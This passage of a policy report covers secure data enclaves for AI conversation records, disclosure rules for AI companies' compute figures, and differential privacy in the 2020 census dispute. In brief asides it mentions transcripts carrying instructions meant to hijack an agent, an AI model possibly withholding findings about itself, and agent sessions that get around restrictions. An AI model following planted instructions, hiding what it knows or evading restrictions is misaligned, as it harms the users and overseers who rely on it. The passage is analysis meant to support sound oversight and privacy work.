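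*Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, had pointed out in March that the check was missing. UK Biobank had also agreed in 2025 not to put family doctors' records on the platform until it had such a check. It was waiting for an automated system because it estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. That estimate was a bad reason to allow unchecked downloads in the meantime, because UK Biobank could have limited how many files researchers took out.

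The harm from the leaks is uncertain. UK Biobank removes names and addresses, and knows of no case where someone re-identified a volunteer without that volunteer's help. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026) accuses the charity of playing down the exposure, because people in such data are often vulnerable to re-identification. Both can be right, since anyone who secretly identified a volunteer would have little reason to tell UK Biobank.

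The incident still supports enclaves over distributing copies of data. UK Biobank closed its platform to every user in a single morning and could review logs dating back to 2024. It has no comparable way to cut off access to the copies it distributed before then, and must ask each institution to delete them.

### Putting AI records in an enclave

UK Biobank withholds unedited notes from medical records because they may reveal who a volunteer is. An AI company can't do the same with conversations, because the text is what researchers want to study. A user who mentions that she is the only vet on her island has identified herself without giving her name. Software can remove most names and phone numbers, but it can't reliably tell which combinations of facts point to one person. The company therefore has to rely more on controlling the environment researchers work in and checking their results.

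A combination of designs would suit such records. A few researchers could read several hundred transcripts in a physical room and use them to write and test instructions for an AI judge. The judge could then read millions of transcripts without showing them to anyone, and the researchers would receive only the totals. Anthropic's pilot in 2026 also used a remote method to answer outsiders' questions.

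Size is another reason to bring researchers to the data. According to the specification for UK Biobank's platform, the biobank's collection was expected to reach about 15 petabytes (15 million gigabytes) within five years, which few universities could store. AI companies' logs are also very large, and researchers who study rare events need large samples of them. If agents misbehave in 100 sessions per million, a random sample of a million sessions would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

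No team can read a million sessions, so researchers need an AI model to do it, and GPUs, the chips that run such models. Older enclaves weren't designed for this. When NORC's enclave turned twenty this year, a data scientist there was still looking forward to using GPUs to host language models inside it. AI companies have plenty of GPUs, but they could use them to serve customers or train models instead. An access agreement should say how much computing time each project gets. Otherwise a company could approve an unwelcome study and then give it too little computing time.

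Researchers will also want AI assistants to write their code and summarise transcripts. An ordinary assistant would send the data out over the internet, so the enclave has to run its own. The assistant should have no more access than the researcher using it, because transcripts can contain instructions written to hijack an agent, and the assistant might follow them. Researchers should also be able to bring in a model from another developer, because a study of Claude that depends entirely on Claude's judgement would miss whatever Claude overlooks or withholds.

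Models trained inside the enclave are harder to check before release than tables. A researcher might train a small model to recognise misbehaving agents and want to share it with other scientists. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee warned that a model trained on volunteers' records could later reproduce them, and a checker can't find a memorised conversation by reading a model's millions of parameters. A model should stay in the enclave unless tests can show that it reveals nothing private.

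### Cost and delay

The research foundation Wellcome provided £20m to set up UK Biobank's platform. Checking results by hand could cost another £4m a year, assuming each of the 80 checkers costs £50,000. That is about £800 a year for each of the nearly 5,000 people who use the platform in a typical month. At the same ratio, an AI company with 300 active researchers would need about five checkers. It should probably hire more, since conversations take longer to check than tables, but the cost would still be small for a company that trains frontier models.

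The closure of UK Biobank's platform delayed the work of researchers who relied on it, and they complained of missed thesis deadlines and conference papers at risk. UK Biobank first expected to reopen the platform in early May, then in September. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) announced that researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not download results. UK Biobank would then check a limited number of results by hand, and it hoped to have an automated system by early 2027.

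In October an outside security firm approved the platform, but UK Biobank still needed permission from the government and the bodies that supply health records, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting about the staged reopening on 16 December, almost eight months after the platform closed.

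Delays like these would make many studies of AI out of date. A researcher who waits six months for admission and two more for her results may describe a model that few people still use. But much of the usual wait comes before researchers enter an enclave. Census researchers wait mostly for proposal reviews and background checks, which they would still need if the Census Bureau sent them copies of the data instead.

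Copies also go out of date. Transcripts that a company shares in January contain nothing about a model it releases in June, whereas an enclave can receive new records every day. The Bennett Institute built OpenSAFELY to give researchers nearly up-to-date records during the pandemic, when the questions changed at least as quickly as they do in AI. A researcher whose code has already passed review could rerun it on records from each new model and compare the results.

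The complaint is more convincing for exploratory work. Someone who is still working out what to measure may want to try several programs in an afternoon, and in an enclave each new one may need approval. A company could reduce the delay by installing common software in advance and letting researchers analyse data freely inside, so that staff check only the results researchers want to take out. It should also publish how long those checks take, because a company that dislikes a finding could otherwise leave it waiting for months without rejecting it.

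## Compute figures when only a few companies contribute

The person who checks results before they leave a secure enclave can usually approve a total over thousands of people because it reveals little about any one of them, but a total over four AI companies can reveal a great deal about the largest. Few companies train frontier models, and each knows its own figures and has a strong motive to work out its rivals'. Statistics offices have long had the same problem with industries such as steelmaking, where a region may have only two or three mills.

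### What researchers want to know

Forecasters start with training compute, the number of operations (additions and multiplications) a computer performs while training a model. Each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text takes roughly six operations for every weight the model uses. A model that uses 500 billion weights and learns from 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Companies rarely publish either number, so outsiders guess, and if they guess double the true value for both, their compute figure will be four times the true one.

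A single compute total for each model can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that a computing operation used to teach a model to reason can improve it far more than one used in pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Reasoning training for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Researchers therefore want separate figures for each stage.

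They also want to know where the rest of the compute goes. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million on chips that perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. That is less than 2% of the quarter's spending. The rest goes to serving customers, testing ideas, producing training data and running the company's own agents, but outsiders don't know in what proportions. The split matters because compute used for research improves future models, while compute used to serve customers mostly brings in revenue now.

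*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. One is algorithmic efficiency, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score. Another is capital share, or compute as a percentage of research spending. A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. A rise in this share could mean that AI is doing more of the work. Chan and colleagues think disclosing efficiency figures would do little harm, since leading companies may want to boast about them. They consider surveys of AI's part in major decisions highly sensitive, because the results would expose a company's strategy. They recommend that governments collect several of the measures in confidence and perhaps publish industry totals.

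Companies have begun to publish some of this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and experiments per researcher had reached a record. But OpenAI's compute had also grown, and the post gives that growth only in percentages, so readers can't tell how many of the extra experiments came from agents and how many from extra chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI-led research, oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. In it, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

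### The cost of secrecy

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes recent progress mainly to better algorithms.

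The error matters for regulation as well as forecasting. California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for safety duties on frontier developers, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anyone who trusted the public estimates had reason to think the threshold covered more Claude models than it did. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

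Anthropic had privately corrected such an estimate before. Willison (2025) posted a note from a writer whom the company had contacted after publication. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The public learns of such corrections only if the writer shares them.

The December statement is still vague because it doesn't specify which models "most" includes. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that the statement undermined plans for an international agreement to slow AI. Those plans rely on monitoring the large computing clusters that frontier training was supposed to need. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic could settle the argument by publishing a few compute figures.

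### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a different kind of figure. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), showed the perplexity of the company's models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of two means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

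The release covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, or seven times as fast. A researcher can't tell why from the perplexity figures alone, but could begin to separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods if they also had the compute used for each model.

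The figures also don't allow a fair comparison between companies. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve, but *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. This lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the paragraph into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided both companies tested the same text.

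Perplexity also doesn't capture capabilities gained after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scored only 137 on a broad index of capabilities, compared with 149 for o3, according to 机器之心. Companies could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be poor at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity is useful evidence of progress, but it can't replace the compute figures.

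### How a total gives a company away

Suppose four companies, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, report a year's training compute to a statistics office. They used 60, 35, 3 and 2 units, and the office wants to publish the total of 100.

The simplest safeguard is a minimum number of contributors, often three. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Four companies pass this test, but the test doesn't account for their sizes.

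A dominance rule withholds a total when the largest one, two or three contributors account for more than a set share of it. With a limit of 85% for the top two, the office would withhold this total, because Ash and Birch account for 95%. But a company's share is only a rough guide to what its rivals can work out. For example, a rule that limits only the largest company's share, to 75%, would allow a total made up of 50, 48, 1 and 1, even though the second company could subtract its own 48 and estimate the largest contribution to within 4%. The same rule would block a total made up of one company with 80 and twenty with 1 each, even though each small company could work out only that the largest contributed at most 99.

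The p-percent rule tests the rival's estimate directly. Birch can get closest to Ash's figure because it has the most to subtract. It takes its own 35 from the published 100 and knows that Ash used at most 65. The truth is 60, so Birch's estimate is only 8.3% too high. A 10% rule withholds any total that lets the second-largest contributor get within 10% of the largest, so the office can't publish this one. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the office withholds T when

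T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁.

Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 6.

Now suppose Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood used 40, 30, 20 and 10 units. The total is still 100. Birch can subtract its own 30, but it doesn't know how much of the remaining 70 belongs to Cedar and Dogwood. It can conclude only that Ash used at most 70, which is 75% above the true figure, so the office can publish the total.

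Statistics offices often keep the value of p secret. If Birch knew that this total had passed a 10% rule, it could infer that Cedar and Dogwood together used at least a tenth as much as Ash, and lower its upper limit for Ash from 70 to 63.6.

The basic rule also assumes that Birch knows nothing about the smaller companies, which is unrealistic in an industry where staff change jobs often and analysts publish estimates of spending. If Birch could estimate the combined compute of Cedar and Dogwood to within 10%, it would place their 30 units between 27 and 33. It could then place Ash's compute between 37 and 43 units, which is within 7.5% of the true figure. The pq rule, a stricter version, allows for such knowledge. Voluntary disclosures weaken the protection further, because Birch could calculate Ash's figure exactly if Cedar and Dogwood published theirs.

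### Subtracting one table from another

Breaking a total down creates more opportunities for subtraction. Suppose the office's full table looks like this, and one company dominates American research.

| Units of compute | Research | Serving customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Chinese companies | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| All companies | 57 | 73 | 130 |

If the office leaves out only the 45, a reader can recover it by subtracting 55 from 100. If it leaves out the 55 as well, a reader can still recover the 45 by subtracting 12 from 57. The office therefore has to withhold all four inner figures, even though three of them may be harmless on their own. Statisticians call this secondary suppression.

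Even then, readers can use the totals to work out a range for the compute American companies used for research. It must be between 27 and 57 units, because all companies together used 57 for research, and the American companies used 100 in all while serving customers took only 73 worldwide. The office must check that this range is wide enough to protect the dominant company.

The same trick, known as differencing, works on tables published separately. In the example of four companies with 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, one report might give the total for all four, 100. Another might cover only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, which excludes Dogwood, and give a total of 90. Both totals pass the 10% rule, but subtracting one from the other gives Dogwood's exact figure, 10.

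If two published totals cover groups that differ by only one company, subtracting one from the other reveals that company's compute. A researcher who could define her own groups might create such a pair by accident, so the office has to compare each new table with everything it has already published. A new entrant's compute can also be estimated from the rise in the total if the other companies' compute barely changes. Random noise would make subtraction less accurate, but with four contributors, enough noise to hide one company's compute would make the total nearly useless.

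### Adding up secret numbers

If the companies don't want to give their figures to a statistics office, they can use secure multi-party computation to calculate a total without showing anyone the inputs. In a simple version, each company splits its figure into three pieces and sends one to each of three computers run by different organisations, perhaps a university, an auditor and a regulator. For a figure below 1,000, the company picks two pieces at random between 0 and 999, then chooses the third so that the last three digits of the sum equal the figure.

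| | University | Auditor | Regulator | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 412 | 871 | 777 | 060 |
| Birch | 905 | 318 | 812 | 035 |
| Cedar | 250 | 664 | 089 | 003 |
| Dogwood | 733 | 127 | 142 | 002 |
| Last three digits of the column's sum | 300 | 980 | 820 | 100 |

The university sees Ash's 412, but it would have been just as likely to see 412 if Ash had used 5 units or 500. The university and the auditor would learn nothing about Ash's figure even if they worked together, because all three organisations would have to collude to recover it. Each organisation adds up its own column and publishes only the result. The three results, 300, 980 and 820, add up to 2,100, and the last three digits are the companies' total, 100.

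Boston used a similar method to study its wage gap. Employers were reluctant to hand over their payrolls, so computer scientists at Boston University built a system that disguised each employer's figures with random numbers. The university received the disguised figures and the Boston Women's Workforce Council received the random numbers, so neither alone could read a payroll. In 2016 the council reported that women at 69 employers, with about 112,600 workers in total, earned about 77 cents for every dollar men earned.

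Boston had enough employers that subtracting one payroll from the total revealed little about any other. Four AI companies are too few for that protection. Multi-party computation hides their inputs from whoever computes the sum, but the total is still 100, and Birch can still subtract its 35. The three computers could apply the p-percent rule to the hidden figures before releasing anything, but a refusal to release the total would reveal that one or two companies dominate.

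The method also can't verify that a company entered a true figure, and hiding the inputs makes false figures harder to spot. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that outside parties such as compute providers could verify usage without disclosing proprietary details. That would work best for companies that rent their chips. Google runs its own data centres, so an auditor would have to inspect Google's records.

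### Other ways to release the figures

The office could publish a range. If it said that the first group of companies used between 50 and 150 units, Birch would learn only that Ash used at most 115, nearly twice what Ash actually used. But the industry's compute could rise from 60 to 120 without changing the published range. When the total crossed 150 and the range changed, Birch would know roughly what the total was and could subtract its own figure again.

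An index shows how fast compute is growing without giving the actual amounts, for example by setting compute in 2025 at 100 and reporting 300 for 2026. This suits a forecaster who only needs the growth rate. But if the actual amount for any one year leaks, anyone can use the index to calculate the amounts for all the other years.

Delaying the release of compute figures works well when compute grows quickly. Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, so a year-old figure is roughly a quarter of the current one. A rival who knows the growth rate can multiply by four to estimate current spending, but can't be sure that the growth has continued. Old figures are nearly as good as new ones for studying long trends, but much less useful to an official deciding this month whether a model needs closer scrutiny.

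Ratios such as capital share show how a company uses its resources without giving the amounts, but they can reveal more than is obvious. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the number of GPUs allocated to them fell by 59.2% in a week, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. If Astra started with 100 GPUs, it lost 59.2 and the other models gained about 50. For that to be a 17.2% rise, the other models must have started with about 293, so Astra had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Revealing this probably does OpenAI little harm, but a rival might learn more from a ratio showing that a company had moved half its research to a new method than from the company's total compute.

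Finally, the companies could let vetted researchers study the figures in an enclave and publish conclusions without totals. A researcher might report, for example, that better algorithms explained most of the improvement in models since 2024. Forecasters would get an answer to their main question, but they couldn't check it themselves, so a second approved researcher should repeat the analysis. The enclave's checkers would still have to make sure that nobody could work out one company's figure by subtraction, because an average growth rate for four companies can expose one of them just as a total can.

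### The case for simply publishing

All these precautions would be unnecessary if the companies published their own figures. Compute totals don't identify users or explain how to build a weapon. They would help lawmakers set thresholds and let the public see how fast AI is advancing. OpenAI already says AI companies, including itself, should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

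The companies reply that publication helps their competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that the perplexity figures give rivals a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and McCandlish says that disclosing Anthropic's training compute hurts the company competitively. A rival that sees both the compute and the loss for a model can judge how efficient the company's methods are. It also learns that the result is achievable with that much compute, which may persuade it to keep working on an idea it was about to abandon. Both men still decided that the public benefit outweighed the competitive harm.

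Their objection is strongest for research in progress and weakest for models already on sale, which rivals can test. Companies should publish the training compute of each released model, rounded and broken down by training stage, within a few months of its release. They could keep their current allocation of research compute confidential, sharing it only with vetted researchers.

A company that publishes alone gives rivals information and gets none in return, which helps explain why so few have done it. Anthropic released its loss curve only after OpenAI did. If all the companies had to publish on the same day, each would receive its rivals' information in exchange for its own.

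## Differential privacy and the 2020 census dispute

Adding random noise to a published total can hide one person's contribution and leave the total almost as accurate, provided enough people contribute to it. Differential privacy is a mathematical rule for deciding how much noise that takes. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census. Many researchers objected that the bureau was damaging good data to prevent an unlikely harm. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned noise altogether.

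### The definition

Imagine two copies of a company's usage data, D and D′, which are identical except that one includes a certain user's records and the other doesn't. A program M answers questions about the data and adds random noise to its answers. M satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one user can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. This maximum factor is 1.11 when epsilon (ε) is 0.1, 2.72 when it is 1, and about 22,000 when it is 10.

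Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain senator is among the users who asked a chatbot about bankruptcy. If the company publishes the number of such users with an epsilon of 1, the journalist's odds can rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, or 73%, even if she already knows what every other user asked. With an epsilon of 0.1, her estimate can rise to at most 52.5%, but with an epsilon of 10 she could become almost certain.

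Differential privacy limits only what a person's own records reveal. If a study finds that 90% of the nurses at a hospital use a chatbot, anyone can guess that a particular nurse there uses it, and could have guessed the same if the study had left her out. Differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach, though some of the census bureau's critics think a measure of privacy should.

### How much noise

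The simplest method starts with the question's sensitivity, which is the most that one person could change the true answer. Call it Δ. The program then draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its density at x is

(1 ÷ 2b) × e^(−|x| ÷ b), where b = Δ ÷ ε.

Removing one person moves the peak by at most Δ. That changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ ÷ b), which equals e^ε, the limit in the definition. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b.

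If a company counts the users who asked for tax advice last month, one user can change the answer by at most 1. With an epsilon of 1, the noise added to the count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the published figure will be within 5 of the true count more than 99% of the time. That error is negligible for a count of a million, but a count of three could easily be published as one or five.

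Sensitivity rises quickly when one user can appear many times. Suppose 100 of a million sampled agent sessions got around a restriction. Protecting a single session takes noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4. But one developer might have run dozens of those sessions, and to protect the developer, the company has to limit how many sessions each user can contribute to the count. With a limit of 50, the standard deviation rises to 71, which makes a count of 100 almost useless. The company could instead count the users who had at least one such session, which brings the sensitivity back to 1. Researchers would then get an accurate figure, but couldn't tell whether a few users accounted for most of the sessions.

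### Repeated questions

Every answer uses up some of the protection. Someone who asks for the same count 100 times and averages the answers reduces the noise from 1.4 to 0.14, and can then round to the exact number. Epsilons add up, so 100 answers with an epsilon of 1 each have a combined epsilon of 100, which is too high to protect anyone.

A company that wants to answer 100 questions with a combined epsilon of 1 can give each an epsilon of 0.01. The noise in each answer then has a standard deviation of 141, which is negligible in a count of a million users but would make a count of the 200 users in a small town unreliable.

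Some tables use less of the privacy budget than this suggests. If a table sorts users by country of residence, each user affects only one figure, so the whole table uses no more of the budget than a single count. There are also tighter methods of adding up the privacy loss from many answers. With these, the noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, but the guarantee may fall short by a tiny amount, called delta. Even so, a fixed budget eventually runs out, and later researchers with good questions may get no answer.

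### The bureau attacks its own census

In 2010 the Census Bureau relied mainly on swapping to protect confidentiality. Before it made its tables, it exchanged the locations of some households with those of others. It then published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people, or almost 500 per person. Many of these statistics described a single census block, which can have just one resident.

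John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, led a team that tried to work backwards from the tables to the records. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) starts with a block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that the block has a single resident, who is white. Another shows that the resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic. Together, the tables give his full record.

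Reconstructing larger blocks requires software. Each published figure, such as a count of exactly one Black woman aged 30 to 34 on a block, is an equation about the missing records, and the software looks for a set of records that satisfies all the equations. The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records fits. It includes one man aged 67 to 69, who is white, while 12 of the 16 residents are Black. Anybody who knows his address and age can learn his race from the tables.

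The team also calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there is only one solution when ages are grouped into narrow bands. An attacker can discover that a block has only one solution without seeing any confidential data.

The reconstructed records have no names. To add them, an attacker matches block, sex and age against another database, such as a marketing list, and then reads off each named person's race and ethnicity. The bureau tried this with lists it had bought from four data companies around 2010. In its early results, 46.5% of reconstructed records exactly matched a real one. The bureau put names to 138 million people and confirmed that 52 million of these matches were correct, or 17% of the population. With an accurate list of names, addresses and ages, the number of confirmed matches rose to 179 million,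 or 58%. The bought lists did worse because only 37% of their entries agreed with the census about where a person lived and their sex and age band.

The 2023 paper emphasises a smaller group of 3.4 million people who lived on blocks with only one solution, were the only residents there of their sex and age band, and did not share their block's most common combination of race and ethnicity. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, measured against their answers before swapping.

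### Would guessing do as well?

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, compared the bureau's reconstruction experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they filled simulated blocks with people of random ages and sexes, and 52.6% of these people matched somebody on the block by chance. Guessing that everyone has the block's most common race and ethnicity is right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the bureau's match rate of 46.5%.

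Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation let several invented people match the same real person, which inflated the rate. They also point out that guessing a block's most common race is always wrong about residents of any other race, so it would have been wrong about all of the 3.4 million. On a block with 95 white and five Asian residents, for example, the guess is 95% accurate overall but wrong about all five Asian residents.

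Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the early totals included lucky guesses along with real discoveries. Their objection does not undermine the later result, but that result covers about 1% of the population and reveals only race and ethnicity, which neighbours often know already. The bureau's researchers say, but did not test, that similar attacks could show whether a child is adopted, whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage or whether a flat has more tenants than its lease allows.

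In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities. The objection is fair for blocks with many solutions, but it can't apply to the 70% of blocks with only one.

### The system used in 2020

For the 2020 census, the bureau built the TopDown Algorithm, which adds noise to counts for the country, then for states, counties and smaller areas down to blocks, and adjusts the results so that they add up. It leaves each state's total population exact, so the noise can't affect how many seats a state gets in the House of Representatives.

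For the data that states use to draw electoral districts, the bureau chose an epsilon of 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. An epsilon of 17.14 allows one person's data to make a result nearly 28 million times as likely, so the formal guarantee is very weak. That guarantee covers the worst case, in which an attacker makes perfect use of every noisy figure at once, and any single figure reveals far less. The better argument for the system is its performance in the bureau's own tests. Abowd and colleagues report that it defeated reconstruction-based attacks, while the alternatives either failed to protect people or damaged the redistricting data too much.

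Adjusting the noisy counts caused much of the trouble. Noise can give a block minus two residents, which the bureau can't publish. Suppose 100 blocks have no Asian residents, and the bureau adds Laplace noise with b = 1 to each count and replaces every negative number with zero. This will add about 50 Asian residents who don't exist. Because the state's total can't change, the bureau must subtract 50 people from other counts. The bureau uses a more careful method than this, but the same problem arises.

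Christopher Kenny and colleagues studied the effect on electoral maps in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021). They used trial data that the bureau had released that April with an epsilon of 12.2. The system tended to undercount places where people of different races or parties lived together, and the errors were large enough to make it hard to draw districts with equal populations. The researchers could still predict a voter's race accurately from the noisy data, so they doubted that making the data less accurate had added much privacy. The bureau raised epsilon to 19.61 in June 2021, after data users complained.

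*Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024), by most of the same researchers, concluded that the final version of the system was about as accurate as swapping. Errors from either method were generally no larger than the census's other errors, such as missing people, but could still be substantial in places with few residents. This is good evidence against the claim that noise ruined the 2020 census, particularly because it comes from critics of the earlier version.

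### What should count as disclosure

Joseph Hotz and seven colleagues argued more broadly in *Balancing data privacy and usability in the federal statistical system* (2022) that statistical agencies give too little weight to what society loses when data becomes less useful. They also argued that differential privacy measures the wrong risk. It limits how much the risk to a person rises because her records are in the data, whereas they thought people care about the overall risk that somebody will identify them and learn something private.

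Ron Jarmin, a senior Census Bureau official, replied with Abowd and others in *An in-depth examination of requirements for disclosure risk assessment* (2023), which compared several measures of risk against a list of criteria. No measure met every criterion, but the kind used in differential privacy met the most and overall risk met the fewest. One difficulty with overall risk is that it depends on what an attacker already knows, which an agency can't control. An attacker who can guess a voter's race from her surname and neighbourhood could do so even if she had never filled in a census form.

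Jarmin and colleagues have the better argument about what an agency can promise. But their measure, epsilon, doesn't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for privacy. A county can't tell from an epsilon whether the noise will lead it to build a school in the wrong place, so the agency has to ask the people who use its data.

### Courts

Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the bureau from using differential privacy. The court ruled in June that the individual plaintiffs lacked standing because the bureau had not yet delivered the redistricting data, so nobody knew whether the noise would dilute their votes. The University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), a brief in a later case, gives this account and argues that the ruling helps make such lawsuits nearly impossible. Alabama dropped its case in September 2021, so the court never decided whether the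 noise was legal.

The Florida plaintiffs behind that brief sued in 2025 over both differential privacy and imputation, which fills in missing people by statistical inference. A federal court dismissed their case in February 2026 and a revised version in July, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. They have appealed to the Supreme Court, but the appeal is about imputation. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* asks the justices to uphold the dismissal. The justices were due to discuss the case on 13 November, and the Supreme Court's docket, *No. 26-205* (2026), showed no decision by 28 November.

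### The ban on noise

The Commerce Department changed the policy without a court ruling. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order dated 4 June, bars the Census Bureau and BEA from adding noise to any statistical product. The agencies should instead make figures less detailed, for example by rounding them or combining groups, and withhold figures only as a last resort. The order took effect immediately, with no chance for the public to comment, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

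The critics who wanted the bureau to return to its 2010 methods did not succeed, because the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, as the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the ban would bring the bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the bureau has called insufficient.

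The law still requires the bureau to keep people's answers confidential. Exact tables without swapping would be easier to attack than the 2010 tables, so the bureau will have to publish less. Dropping a few tables won't be enough. When Abowd's team removed two of its 34 sets of tables, the number of people on blocks with only one solution fell from 97 million to 83 million, still more than a quarter of the population.

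Small places will probably lose the most data. A demographer quoted in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) warned that figures for neighbourhoods and rural communities were at risk. In June, five research and data organisations predicted in the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the order would mean less privacy, less usable data or both. In August, bureau officials conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

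The bureau considers the policy a positive shift towards accuracy and will not change the figures it has already published. It plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish moving the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households, to permitted methods by 2029. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a guide from an association of data users, said in August that the order had already delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely.

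The ban exempts researchers who work in the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, whose reports may still use noise if they carry a disclaimer that the views are the researchers' own. The ban could make confidential access more important, because a researcher who can no longer find a neighbourhood's figures in a public table may have to apply for the records.

The dispute could change again before 2030. The Congress that meets in January will have an early chance to oppose the government's census changes or let them stand, according to Talking Points Memo's *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover* (2026). Hardy (2026) explains in *Counted* that one of the changes under review is a question about citizenship. If the bureau asked that question and published detailed tables of the answers, a reconstruction could expose people's citizenship status, which for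 many would be much more dangerous than exposing their race.

### Noise for AI companies

An AI company is in a better position than the Census Bureau to protect people with differential privacy, because it doesn't have to publish figures for every block and most of its interesting totals cover thousands or millions of users. It could add noise to the statistics it releases each month, perhaps alongside a minimum group size like the one in Anthropic's analysis tool. Facebook added noise when it gave academics a dataset about the links its users saw and shared.

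The company should publish its epsilon and say whether it applies to each session or each user. An epsilon of 1 per session is a weaker guarantee than 1 per user, because a user with 50 sessions could have a combined epsilon of 50. The company should also let researchers try out noisy data before it finalizes the settings. Outsiders used the Census Bureau's 2021 trial data to find errors while the bureau could still correct them.

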